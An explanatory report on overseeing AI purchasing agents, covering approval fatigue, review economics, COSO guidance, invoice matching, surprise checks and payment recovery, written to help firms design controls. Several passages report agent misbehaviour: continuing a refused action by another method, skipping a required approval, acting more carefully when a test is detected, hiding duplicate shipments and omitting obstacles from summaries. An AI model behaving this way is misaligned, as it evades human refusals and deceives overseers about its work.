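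### How often people approve what agents ask

The largest figures on approving agents' actions come from software development, where coding agents ask permission before running commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests.

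Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not risking their own work, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. Still, the decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much.

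*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried to buy two things nobody had asked for. Depending on which of three permission systems participants used, 35% to 61% of those asked approved $12 of travel insurance, and 32% to 61% approved a $25 airport lounge pass. They weren't spending their own money, and some may have thought the insurance was a good idea, but a purchasing agent's unnecessary purchases will often seem like good ideas too.

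Some people avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users automatically allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. A manager who automatically approved anything labelled "supplies" would be making the same mistake.

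### What makes an approval real

An approver needs enough time, information that didn't come from the agent, and the power to refuse. The approval also has to apply to one exact purchase, so that nobody can change the purchase afterwards.

Time matters because some checks, such as finding a contract and comparing its prices with an order, can't be done in a few seconds. It's less clear that time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that some studies found more reliance and others found less.

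The approver also needs evidence from outside the agent's summary and the vendor's paperwork. *How to spot a fake AI generated invoice*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, explains that AI can make an invoice look like a photocopy of a creased paper original. Inspecting the invoice more closely therefore won't help much. The software should show the approver the same independent records that an AI checker would need, such as the contract and the delivery record.

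*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. If the agent has split a purchase into two $4,900 orders, the manager can't tell from the second order alone that the purchase was split. The approval screen should therefore list recent orders for similar goods.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the relevant line of the contract is therefore more useful than a persuasive paragraph from the agent on why the price is fair.

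Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. For a large purchase, the manager could write down a reasonable price before seeing the agent's choice. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first opinion.

An approver's doubts only help if the approver feels able to stop the payment. *Smarter than your boss?* (2026), a study by the Australian bank CommBank, surveyed 1,126 employees, managers and business owners about payment scams. Where a scam had succeeded, 42% of employees said they had felt suspicious at the time. High workplace stress was also more common in organisations where scams succeeded (59%) than where they failed (38%). People may remember more suspicion than they felt, and stressful workplaces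 may have other weaknesses. But if even half of those employees remember correctly, someone who already had doubts could have stopped many of the scams.

The firm should let the operations manager hold any payment without needing the director's permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the approver not benefit from saying yes, so if the operations manager needs the equipment by Friday, someone else should approve that order.

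When a person refuses an agent's request, the agent must not pursue it another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software worker described refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued using a different method. The worker couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusal. If a manager rejects a $3,800 projector, the purchasing software should send any similar request back to that manager with a note about the earlier rejection.

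Finally, the approved purchase and the actual purchase have to match. *Provable Authority* describes two ways they can differ even with human buyers. Someone may change a vendor's bank account after a manager approves the invoice, or two people may approve payments on a screen that doesn't match the file sent to the bank. The protocol's single-use permissions should prevent both, because a permission becomes invalid if the payee, account or amount changes.

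An approval should also become invalid if the goods change. Suppose the manager approves 20 chairs at $190 each, and the order later becomes 10 chairs at $380 each. The vendor, the account and the $3,800 total are unchanged, but the firm gets half as many chairs.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an order is bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a bad order, and *A* the amount the firm would lose if nobody caught it. On average, a review saves *p* × *d* × *A*. If the review costs *r*, it is worth doing when

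*p* · *d* · *A* > *r*

Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are bad and a careful reviewer catches 80% of them. Each review takes 12 minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $12. Review pays for itself when catching a bad order saves more than $12 ÷ (0.02 × 0.80), or $750. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 20%, that threshold rises to $3,000.

| Reviewer | Bad orders caught | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
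| Careful | 80% | $750 |
| Tired | 20% | $3,000 |
| As good as Anthropic's testers on average | 13.6% | about $4,400 |
| As good as those testers after 50 requests | about 5% | $12,000 |

The last two rows use catch rates from coding, so they are only illustrations. They also slightly overstate the cost of review by tired reviewers, who usually spend less than 12 minutes. A ten-second glance costs about 17 cents, so it can pay for itself even if it rarely catches anything, but it saves much less than a careful review. On vendor C's $4,100 invoice, a careful review costs $12 and saves $65.60 on average, while a glance that catches 5% of bad orders costs 17 cents and saves $4.10.

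The amount at risk may differ a lot from the price. If the firm can return $900 of chairs for a $90 fee, a mistaken order risks only about $90, so a $12 review isn't worth the money. Changing a vendor's bank details costs nothing, but it can send every later payment to a thief.

The firm's $5,000 spending limit now looks too high. With a 2% error rate, a careful review of a $3,800 order saves about $61 on average. If the agent got only 0.3% of its orders wrong, a review would be worth its cost only for orders above $5,000. The firm can estimate the error rate from past orders. It can estimate *d* by adding a few fake bad orders to the manager's queue with the payments blocked, as it would to test an AI checker. The formula leaves out the cost of delays and of wrongly rejected orders. Including these would raise the threshold somewhat.

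### Why more approvals can mean less checking

A reviewer has limited time, so each extra order to approve leaves less time for the others. Suppose a company's agent places 100 orders a day, of which 90 are for $100 and ten are for $4,000, and the reviewer has two hours to check them. Each order gets 72 seconds if all 100 need approval, but 12 minutes if only the ten large ones do.

At the same 2% error rate, a reviewer who carefully checks only the ten large orders and catches 80% of the bad ones saves 0.02 × 0.80 × $40,000, or $640 a day. If the reviewer has to approve ten times as many orders, 100 in all, and catches only 20% of the bad ones, the saving falls to 0.02 × 0.20 × $49,000, or $196 a day, less than a third as much.

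*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation that assumed reviewers tire. Dangerous actions got through more often when the reviewer saw every action than when the reviewer saw about two-thirds of them.

A fraudster could wear down the person who approves invoices by sending dozens of small, genuine-looking ones before the fake one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

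However, asking less often isn't enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for when the agent could act alone, so they received about 11 approval requests instead of 18. They approved actions they hadn't asked for more often than the people who decided on every action. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had banned a type of action never saw requests for it. But 81% of the rules people wrote just told the agent to ask, so they had mostly postponed their decisions.

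What the firm asks a person to approve may matter as much as how often it asks. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of them probably wanted a better plan and weren't worried about danger, but they were clearly reading the plans. The operations manager might pay more attention to a monthly list of what the agent intends to buy, and why, than to 40 separate orders. The software would then allow only orders that match the approved list.

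### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Many companies design their financial controls using a framework from COSO, which several accounting bodies sponsor. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published in February 2026, applies that framework to generative AI, including agents that carry out tasks. It tells firms to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence, and to match the amount of human checking to the risk.

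COSO wants firms to separate the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve or review its output. Configuration includes the instructions the AI receives, the sources it can consult and the thresholds at which it acts, as well as technical settings. COSO says firms should keep a history of changes to these and be able to undo them.

One of COSO's examples is an agent that reconciles accounts. It records a match automatically only if its confidence is above a set threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone must then check a sample of the results.

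Suppose the agent clears invoices by itself when it is at least 95% confident, and the bookkeeper reviews the rest. Lowering the threshold to 90%, and then to 85%, shortens the bookkeeper's queue. Each change seems small, and the bookkeeper has an honest reason to want it, but after a year the agent may be clearing invoices that nobody would have trusted it with at the start. COSO calls this "threshold creep" and also lists malicious configuration changes as a possible fraud.

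COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI's output and checking it independently. If the AI matches entries to documents and a manager approves the entries by looking only at the AI's output, the manager is relying on the AI. If the manager redoes the matching, for every item or for a sample, COSO calls this non-reliance. For financial reporting controls, a company that relies on the AI needs stronger evidence that the AI works, including records of its instructions, configuration and model version.

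The two approvals may look identical in the firm's records, since both show the manager's name next to the invoice. The firm should therefore record what the manager compared as well as the decision.

COSO's guidance is professional advice with brief illustrative examples, and COSO doesn't report testing whether firms that follow it lose less money. But the advice fits the evidence that people who see only a computer's answer often accept it.

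### Who controls the agent's settings

COSO lists separating configuration from approval as one of many controls. For purchasing agents, it should probably be the most important separation of duties.

When employees do the buying, several people make new decisions for each purchase. An office manager who wants to favour a friend's company has to do so with every order, and each time a colleague might notice. When an agent does the buying, whoever writes its instructions, sets its limits and maintains its vendor list has already made many of those decisions. Adding one sentence to the instructions, such as "prefer vendors who deliver within two days", could steer a year of orders to the friend's company.

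If the person who changes the agent's instructions also approves its orders, nobody else may ever see the change. An office manager with both powers wouldn't need to persuade a colleague to help, because the agent would do the colleague's part of the work without asking why its instructions had changed.

The review formula also supports having a person review changes to the agent's settings. A change can affect everything the agent spends, which in this firm is up to $25,000 a month. If 2% of changes are bad and reviewers catch 80% of those, a review saves up to $400 on average in the first month alone. That is more than the $120 it would cost for two people to spend an hour each on the review.

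In the 40-person firm, the office manager could maintain the agent's instructions and limits, since the agent has taken over much of the office manager's job. The finance manager and the director would both have to approve any change before it takes effect, and the operations manager would approve individual orders. The finance manager would still enter new vendors, with the operations manager's approval. No one could both change the agent and approve its purchases, although the separation isn't perfect because the finance manager also reconciles the bank statement.

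The software has to enforce the approvals. If the office manager has an administrator password that skips them, the firm is relying on policy alone. Outside consultants and the software company's support staff may also have this access, so the firm should ask who can change the settings and set up an alert for every change.

Individual checks are still necessary even when the firm controls the settings. A forged invoice can fool a perfectly configured agent, and the software company can change the underlying model without anyone at the firm touching a setting. COSO advises reassessing the risks when this happens.

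### Is human review too slow to be worth it?

The case against human review is strong for small, routine orders. If the agent buys 100 items for $100 each in a month, reviewing them all carefully costs $1,200 and saves about $160. Delays can also raise prices, as slow approvals did in Punjab. OpenAI makes a similar argument about coding agents, which can't stop every few minutes to ask for permission. *Running Codex safely* says low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless and higher-risk ones should wait for review.

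Automated checks may also be better than people at catching dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test, its check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. The comparison favours the check, because the commands were clearly dangerous and it was built to spot them. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A purchasing checker could similarly treat an old approval as a new one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

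People can also supervise agents without approving each step. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising purchases this way works only if the firm can still cancel the order when someone objects.

Government purchase cards show what can happen when an organisation drops advance approval and then neglects the review meant to replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* reports that the cards were credited with lowering administrative costs, but that audits found waste, fraud and abuse, often where controls were weak. In 2002, US Defense Department auditors found 31 officials who were each responsible for more than 100 card accounts. At the average of about 46 purchases per card a year, each official would have had over 4,600 purchases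 to review.

The objection holds for cables and printer paper, but some small orders have lasting effects. The first $200 order from a new vendor puts that vendor on the approved list, and a $50 subscription may renew for years.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $40 cable from an approved vendor | Agent, within its limits | A $12 review would save about 64 cents |
| $3,800 of equipment from an approved vendor | Operations manager | A $12 review saves about $61 |
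| New vendor or new bank details | Finance manager and operations manager | Every later payment depends on it |
| Contract that renews or that the firm can't cancel | Director | The total cost can far exceed the first payment |
| Change to the agent's instructions or limits | Finance manager and director | It affects every later order |

The agent shouldn't decide which of these rows an order belongs in. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) told a procurement agent that orders above $10,000 needed human approval, then had it try to place a $45,000 order ten times with different wording. It asked for approval nine times. In the other run, it found the right rule but reached the wrong conclusion. As with spending limits, ordinary software should make the comparison and send the order to a person.

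## How are purchases checked after the order is placed?

The operations manager has approved an order for 20 chairs at $190 each, or $3,800 in total. The vendor could still send the wrong chairs or bill too much, and the firm could pay twice or pay the wrong account. Later checks have to catch these problems.

### Comparing three documents

The three-way match compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice before the firm pays. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) lists the details these documents need: a specific description of the item, the quantities ordered, received and billed, the condition of the goods, and the price per unit. An invoice for "office furniture, $3,800" is too vague to match. If the team lead accepts only 18 of the 20 chairs, the firm should pay 18 × $190, or $3,420.

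| Mismatch | Possible explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordered and billed, 18 received | Second delivery on its way, miscount, or billing for missing goods | Pay for 18 and ask about the rest |
| Ordered at $190, billed at $209 | Price rise, old price list, or overcharging | Hold the invoice and check the contract |
| 20 ordered, 24 received and billed | Vendor's mistake, or someone changed the order | Find out who agreed to the extra four |
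| $120 fee that isn't on the order | Forgotten delivery charge, or an invented one | Check the contract |
| Invoice with no order | Purchase outside the system, or a fake invoice | Don't pay until someone identifies the purchase |

Firms usually accept small differences between the invoice and the order, because investigating a $3 postage charge would cost more than $3. The tolerance should have a dollar cap as well as a percentage, since 2% allows an extra $76 on the $3,800 chair order but $1,000 on a $50,000 order. A vendor who worked out the tolerance could still add $75 to each of 100 similar invoices and collect an extra $7,500, so the software should add up each vendor's small differences over the year. The quantity needs no tolerance, because chairs are easy to count.

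The match doesn't prevent fraud if one party produces all three documents, because a thief who writes the order, the delivery record and the invoice can make them agree even if no chairs exist. An agent can accidentally weaken the match by filling in the delivery record from the vendor's "delivered" email, since the vendor has then supplied two of the three documents. The team lead should therefore enter the count, and the software should hide the ordered quantity until then so that the lead isn't tempted to copy the 20 from the screen.

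Errors can also occur when records change between the check and the payment. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, an agent must match six invoices line by line. The agent's first reading of one delivery record triggers a correction for rejected units, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. An agent that relied on that first reading could pay for goods the firm had sent back. The payment software should repeat the match just before sending payment.

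### When there is nothing to unpack

Services and software need a substitute for the delivery record. For services, Paylocity's *The Importance of Three-Way Matching in Accounts Payable* recommends that the person who ordered the work confirm that it met the contract. This person knows what the firm asked for, but could confirm work that a friend never did. It is safer to ask someone else who saw the result, such as the employees who attended a training course.

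For software, the firm can use its own sign-in records to check how many of its accounts are in use. An agent can do this more easily than it can count physical goods such as chairs. Suppose the firm pays for 25 accounts at $12 each a month and only 19 people use them. The $300 bill is correct, because the firm ordered 25 accounts, but $72 of it is wasted on the six unused ones. A usage page on the vendor's website is weaker evidence than the firm's own records, because the vendor controls it.

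A subscription also needs a new confirmation before each renewal. Otherwise, proof that someone used the software in its first month could justify years of payments.

Firms often pay for a year of software in advance, before they can check what was delivered. GAO's 2000 guide describes when US agencies could pay first and verify delivery later. The limit was then $25,000 per invoice, and the normal check had to be impractical because of distance. The supplier also needed a good record with the agency and had to agree to repair or replace anything unsatisfactory. A firm could apply these two supplier conditions to its own advance payments.

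### Bank records and supplier statements

Bank reconciliation compares the firm's list of payments with the bank's. A payment that appears only on the bank's list may be unauthorised. One that appears only on the firm's list may not have cleared yet, or the agent may have recorded a payment it never made.

The software should compare each payment's destination with the vendor master file as well as comparing totals. If $3,800 went to a thief's account instead of the vendor's, both lists would still show $3,800. The software should also get the bank's list directly from the bank, because an agent that supplies both lists can make them agree.

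GAO's Green Book distinguishes between doing a reconciliation and monitoring it, which means checking that the reconciliation was done properly and looking for recurring discrepancies. If software takes over the reconciliation, the finance manager should still do the monitoring.

A supplier statement is a vendor's list of the invoices it has sent and the payments it has received. It can expose a diverted payment, because the firm's books will show the invoice as paid while the statement shows it as unpaid. It can also reveal a missing invoice or a credit the firm forgot to use. A dishonest vendor may leave credits off, so the statement is better evidence of what the firm owes than of what the vendor owes. The finance manager should request it from the vendor's contact on file, without going through the agent.

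### Why duplicate payments get through

The simplest defence against paying an invoice twice is to reject any invoice with the same number as one the firm has already paid. This works only if the vendor and the firm enter the number the same way each time.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *DFAS Controls over Duplicate Payments in One Pay Were Generally Effective* (2012) shows how a check for duplicate payments can fail. The Pentagon's payment system stopped an invoice automatically only if five fields matched an earlier one: two contract reference numbers, the invoice number, the date and the amount. A second tool looked for less exact matches, but it ignored invoices of $250 or less and pairs entered more than 25 days apart.

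Staff paid one $250 invoice three times because they entered the contract number differently each time. In another case, the system flagged an invoice as a possible duplicate, but an employee changed one letter in a reference number, noted that it wasn't a duplicate, and the payment went through.

The auditors examined 331 possible duplicate payments and found that 11 were real duplicates, worth $162,547. The second tool had missed nine of them and flagged the other two, which Navy staff wrongly cleared. The sample included only payments already made, so it can't show how many duplicates the controls had stopped.

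The 40-person firm should compare vendors, amounts and descriptions as well as invoice numbers, and search at least a year back. It should also look for vendors that appear twice in the master file, since it could pay the same invoice once under each entry.

Looser searches produce more false alarms. In the UK's National Fraud Initiative, public bodies compare their payment and payroll records to find fraud and errors. SPT, a Scottish transport body, received 609 matches from the initiative, and its staff found no fraud or error in any of them (SPT, *NFI outcomes*, 2025). SPT makes many regular payments, which can look like duplicates. A firm can avoid some of these alarms by listing the dates and amounts of the rent and other repeat payments it expects.

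Someone also has to follow up the warnings. Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) reports 260 duplicate payments worth £1.1 million, up from 146 worth £0.8 million in the previous exercise. Part of the increase came from 37 payments that public bodies had been slow to review last time. Audit Scotland also attributes the increase partly to better follow-up at many bodies, so it doesn't necessarily mean they made more duplicate payments.

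### Checking every transaction

Checking every invoice by hand is expensive, so US agencies began checking random samples of smaller invoices in the 1960s. According to GAO's 2000 guide, sampling saves money if the cost of checking the sample plus the expected losses from errors in the unchecked invoices is less than the cost of checking every invoice.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices and each costs $12 to check. Checking them all costs $12,000. Checking a 10% sample costs $1,200. If the unchecked invoices contain $5,000 of errors, sampling costs $6,200 in total, which is still cheaper than checking everything. But if software can check all 1,000 for $100 and catch most of the errors, the firm no longer has a reason to sample.

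| Check | Can software run it on every transaction? | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way match | Yes | Count the goods and judge their quality |
| Bank reconciliation | Yes, every day | Explain payments that don't match |
| Duplicate search | Yes | Distinguish duplicates from repeat purchases |
| Orders just below a limit | Yes | Find out why they cluster there |
| Unit price comparison | Yes, for standard goods | Decide whether quality explains the price |
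| Supplier statements | Yes, for vendors that send them | Settle disagreements |
| Whether the firm needed the item | Only partly | Review a sample of purchases |

To detect clusters of orders just below a limit, the software counts orders in equal price bands. If the limit is $5,000 and the agent placed six orders between $4,000 and $4,499 but 31 between $4,500 and $4,999, someone should review the second group. If the firm then lowers the limit to $3,000 and a new cluster appears around $2,900, the agent or the people sending it requests are probably sizing orders to stay below the limit.

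Comparing unit prices can reveal overpayments that the three-way match misses, because the order and the invoice may show the same inflated price. According to *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (2026), existing automated warnings are mostly based on how a purchase was made, such as whether there was only one bidder, and not on the price. The paper develops a price check for Ukraine's public purchasing system, with an auditor judging the results. The auditor's verdicts differed between a round where the software's verdict was visible and one where it was hidden, in a way consistent with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This is another reason to have reviewers judge a price before they see the software's verdict.

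When software checks every purchase, the main limit is how many alerts people have time to review. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) compared several methods of detecting payment fraud. Simple rules caught every fraud, but only 4.7% of their alerts were correct. XGBoost, a method that learns from past cases, missed 3.2% of the frauds, but 74.4% of its alerts were correct. At $12 per review, finding each fraud would cost about $255 with the rules and $16 with XGBoost.

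The paper used a standard set of card transactions and made-up business payments, so these rates may not hold for invoices. A small firm also has few past frauds to train a model on, so it will probably have to start with simple rules and adjust the ones that produce the most false alarms.

Cheltenham Borough Council has published an audit that checked a year of payments by several councils and other organisations for duplicates. The auditors kept the number of alerts manageable by looking for innocent explanations, such as a credit note, before contacting the payments team. They passed on 73 suspected duplicates worth about £37,000, or 0.0175% of the payments analysed.

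### A record of what the agent did

When a check finds a bad payment, the firm has to work out what went wrong. An employee can explain a decision, at least roughly, but for an agent's decision the firm needs a record made at the time.

| Part of the record | Entry for the chairs |
|---|---|
| Authority | Operations manager's grant to the agent, with its dates and approved vendors |
| Limits then in force | $5,000 per order, $25,000 per month, $9,150 already spent |
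| Agent | Exact model version and instruction version |
| Documents read | Copies of the quotes, contract and purchasing policy |
| Approval | Operations manager, for 20 chairs at $190, with the evidence shown on the screen |
| Delivery | Team lead's count |
| Payment | Amount, account and reference number from the bank |
| Later events | Returns, refunds and disputes |

A worked example in *TRACE* (2026) shows why the record needs the limits and the documents. An agent handled a $45,000 invoice using a written procedure that required a procurement review only at $50,000 or more. The company had lowered this threshold to $25,000 without updating the procedure. The vendor's record was flagged as needing a review, but the agent ignored the flag because the procedure didn't require checking it. The order itself showed the procurement approval as pending, but the agent still concluded that the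 three-way match was satisfied.

If the company's record contained only "approved, documents match", an investigator might blame the model and replace it, and the next model would follow the same outdated procedure. If the record also included that procedure and the limit actually in force, the investigator could see that the company had to correct its instructions.

The parts of the record often sit in different systems. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, recommend giving each transaction a shared identifier that follows it from start to finish. Both work for PwC, a consulting firm that sells help with such controls. They also suggest testing whether the company could reconstruct a randomly chosen purchase if an auditor asked. The 40-person firm could try this once a month.

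The agent must not be able to edit the record. It might change an entry to hide a mistake, or wrongly change a true entry to match its notes. Each system should write its own part, so the payment entry comes from the payment system. *Provable Compliance* proposes a design in which the system can add entries but never change old ones. If a customer later disputes a payment, a new record links to the original.

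Software can make tampering with the purchase record visible by storing a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. This doesn't detect entries that were false when they were made, so the firm still has to compare the record with bank records and the delivered goods.

The agent's own summary is weak evidence because the agent may get it wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents can make up answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate their confidence. They may also fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work. Even an honest summary can be wrong if the agent misunderstands a reply. In the *AGIBenchmark* invoice task, the accounting system first replies "submitted", and the agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened. A reviewer can use the summary to find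 the right documents but should still check the documents themselves.

### Surprise checks for an agent

Surprise audits and mandatory vacations probably work partly because employees fear being caught. A firm can't rely on that fear with an agent, so it has to design these checks to find errors.

The closest equivalent of a surprise audit is a planted invoice. The finance manager takes a real old invoice, changes one detail, such as the quantity or the bank account, and sends it through the usual channel. The payment system blocks the payment after the agent has made its decision. Only the finance manager and the director know which invoices are fake, and they remove them from the books afterwards.

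*AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses a similar method to test invoice checkers built by AI models. It scores each checker on 60 invoices, and the builders never see examples of several fault types. A firm should likewise plant errors that its instructions don't mention. The benchmark also gives credit for naming the right fault and explaining it well enough for a person to act on it. This matters because an agent that rejects an invoice for the wrong reason may accept the next one with the same fault.

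A few planted invoices can't prove that an agent is reliable. An agent that misses 14% of such invoices would still catch all 20 in a test about one time in 20. With 60 planted invoices, an agent with the same chance of catching them all would have a miss rate of about 5%. The firm can combine results from several months if the model and instructions haven't changed.

In the second check, a person redoes some of the agent's work without warning. Each month, the bookkeeper picks ten random invoices and matches them from the original documents before looking at the agent's answers. This can catch errors that nobody thought to plant.

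A purchasing agent's equivalent of a mandatory vacation is a week in which a person or a system running on a different model does its job. The replacement should work without the agent's notes, which may pass on bad habits, such as Grok's policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vendors may tell the replacement about promises the agent made, and staff get practice working without the agent in case it fails.

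Researchers have tried versions of some of these checks. Benchmarks include deliberately faulty invoices, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands to test human reviewers. In Vaid's programming experiments, bringing in a fresh agent after a cheat had been accepted reduced later cheating. Auditors ordinarily redo a sample of the work, and COSO recommends doing the same for AI. None of these experiments took place in a firm's purchasing department, so a firm would have to measure how well the checks work there.

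AI models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes planted invoices a less reliable check. A vendor called "Test Supplies" is an obvious clue, and so is an invoice from a vendor with no order history. If the agent is more careful when it detects a possible test, the firm will overestimate how many real errors the agent catches. The agent can also mistake a real invoice for a test and approve it on the assumption that no money will move.

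Planted errors are harder to recognise as tests if the firm makes them by changing a single detail in a genuine invoice. The firm should also compare the agent's results on planted errors with its results on real ones. If the agent catches 19 of 20 planted errors but only 12 of 20 real errors found by the bookkeeper or in supplier statements, the planted errors are too easy to catch or too easy to recognise as tests. The firm should then rely on the result for real errors.

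### Getting the money back

A mistake is cheapest to fix before the vendor ships the goods or the bank sends the money. Consumer rights to cancel an online order generally don't cover businesses, so the firm should ask for a cancellation period in its contracts. It can also hold routine payments for a day or two, as long as they still arrive on time. If someone finds an error during the hold, the firm can cancel the payment instead of having to recover it.

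After that, the chances depend partly on how the firm paid.

| Payment method | How the firm might recover the money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Chargeback, in which the card issuer reverses the payment | Deadlines, and proof that the purchase qualifies |
| US bank-to-bank (ACH) payment | Reversal of certain errors, usually within five banking days | The money may already be gone |
| Wire transfer | Request through the bank to return the money | Often needs the recipient's consent |
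| Digital currency | Refund from the recipient | Usually no way to force a reversal |

A chargeback can help if the goods never arrived or someone stole the card details. It probably won't help a firm whose agent ordered 3,000 gloves by mistake, because the vendor delivered what the agent ordered. The firm would have to rely on the vendor's returns policy.

The five-day deadline is a reason to reconcile every day. If the firm checks its bank records only once a month, it will usually find a mistaken ACH payment too late to reverse it.

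Overpayments to genuine vendors are often recoverable. During six months of fiscal year 1993, a US defence payment centre processed $751 million in cheques that contractors had returned, according to GAO's *Contract Management*. GAO examined $392 million of these and found that about 78% were overpayments. But some contractors kept the extra money. One overpayment of $7.5 million remained outstanding for eight years, which cost the government nearly $5 million in interest.

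The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022–2024* (2025) covers 819 duplicate payments in England, worth £11 million. The text says public bodies recovered 93% of the money, but a table in the same report describes that amount as "in recovery", so some may not have arrived yet. In one case, Luton Borough Council confused two vendors with similar names and made a duplicate payment of £34,000. It got the money back only after threatening legal action.

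If the firm overpays a vendor it still buys from, it may be able to deduct the excess from the next invoice, so its contracts should allow this. Deduction won't work with a thief, who won't send another invoice. The firm should therefore keep its agent from paying new vendors by wire or digital currency, and have it pay by card or after delivery instead.

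## What can a small business do without separate staff?

A 40-person firm can have one employee approve a purchase, another pay for it and a third check the bank statement. In a three-person firm, one employee often does all the paperwork, and a sole trader has no colleagues.

### What fraud costs small firms

In the 2026 ACFE survey, the median loss across 459 cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees was $126,000. This was the highest of the four size groups, although the other groups' medians were close, at $100,000 to $123,000. The same loss does far more damage to a small firm. For a firm with $1 million in annual revenue, it equals more than six weeks of revenue.

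| Share of cases | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Billing fraud | 28% | 18% |
| Check and payment tampering | 18% | 8% |
| False expense claims | 19% | 10% |
| Corruption | 40% | 42% |
| Management review in place | 41% | 79% |
| Data monitoring in place | 17% | 58% |
| Surprise audits in place | 16% | 52% |
| Hotline in place | 24% | 85% |

These figures show that small firms suffer a different mix of frauds, not that they suffer fraud more often. Billing fraud and payment tampering are easiest for someone who handles both the invoices and the bank account, which is normal in a small office. Corruption is about equally common in both groups, perhaps because a kickback needs only a willing vendor and some influence over who gets the work.

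An older ACFE survey supports the same conclusion. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2018), a lack of controls contributed to 42% of frauds at small businesses and 25% at larger ones. Tips exposed 29% of frauds at small businesses and 44% at larger ones.

A hotline would make little sense in a three-person firm, because everybody would know who had called. But customers and vendors report fraud too, and a small firm can make it easy for them to reach the owner, for example by printing the owner's phone number on every order. This matters more once an agent handles the firm's email, because a vendor's complaint about the agent may otherwise go to the agent.

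The survey's small firms include some with 90 employees. A three-person firm that loses $8,000 is unlikely to hire a certified fraud investigator, so the data probably provide little information about the smallest businesses.

### Substitutes for a second employee

GAO's Green Book accepts compensating controls where an organisation has too few people to separate duties. It suggests that managers in smaller organisations add a level of review, check randomly chosen transactions against their documents, periodically count the organisation's property, and check other people's reconciliations.

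GAO also thinks small organisations have an advantage because their managers are closer to the work. The owner of a three-person firm, unlike the finance director of a large company, knows without looking it up whether the firm bought a workbench last month.

The most detailed guidance is in a 2019 guide from the Office of the Washington State Auditor for local governments with fewer than 20 or even 10 employees. It includes a plan for an accounting department of one clerk, with a second person who only oversees the clerk's work.

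| Duty | Clerk | Oversight person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing vendors | Gets quotes or bids | Reviews and signs all orders and contracts |
| Paying bills | Enters invoices and prepares checks | Reads the documents, approves the invoices, signs and mails the checks |
| Bank account | Prepares the reconciliation | Reviews it and sees the bank's records directly |
| Equipment | Keeps the list | Checks that everything on it is still there |

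Segregating duties is not "all or nothing", according to the Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Think you're too small to segregate duties?* (2021). An organisation can separate duties where possible and use oversight for the rest. The person providing oversight can be an elected official, a paid contractor or someone from a neighbouring government that wants the same help in return.

The 2019 guide strongly advises against letting one person both process and authorise payments. If there is no alternative, it recommends a second review, a background check and a bond, which is insurance against an employee's dishonesty. A firm can't run a background check on an agent. A policy that covers employee theft may not cover an agent's mistakes, so the owner should ask the insurer whether it does.

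In a small business, the owner usually handles oversight. Santa Clara University advises owners not to let anyone else sign checks, and to have bank statements sent to a separate address, such as their home. A bookkeeper who opens the envelope first could remove a page. With an agent, the equivalent is for the owner to log in to the bank directly instead of reading the agent's summary of the statement.

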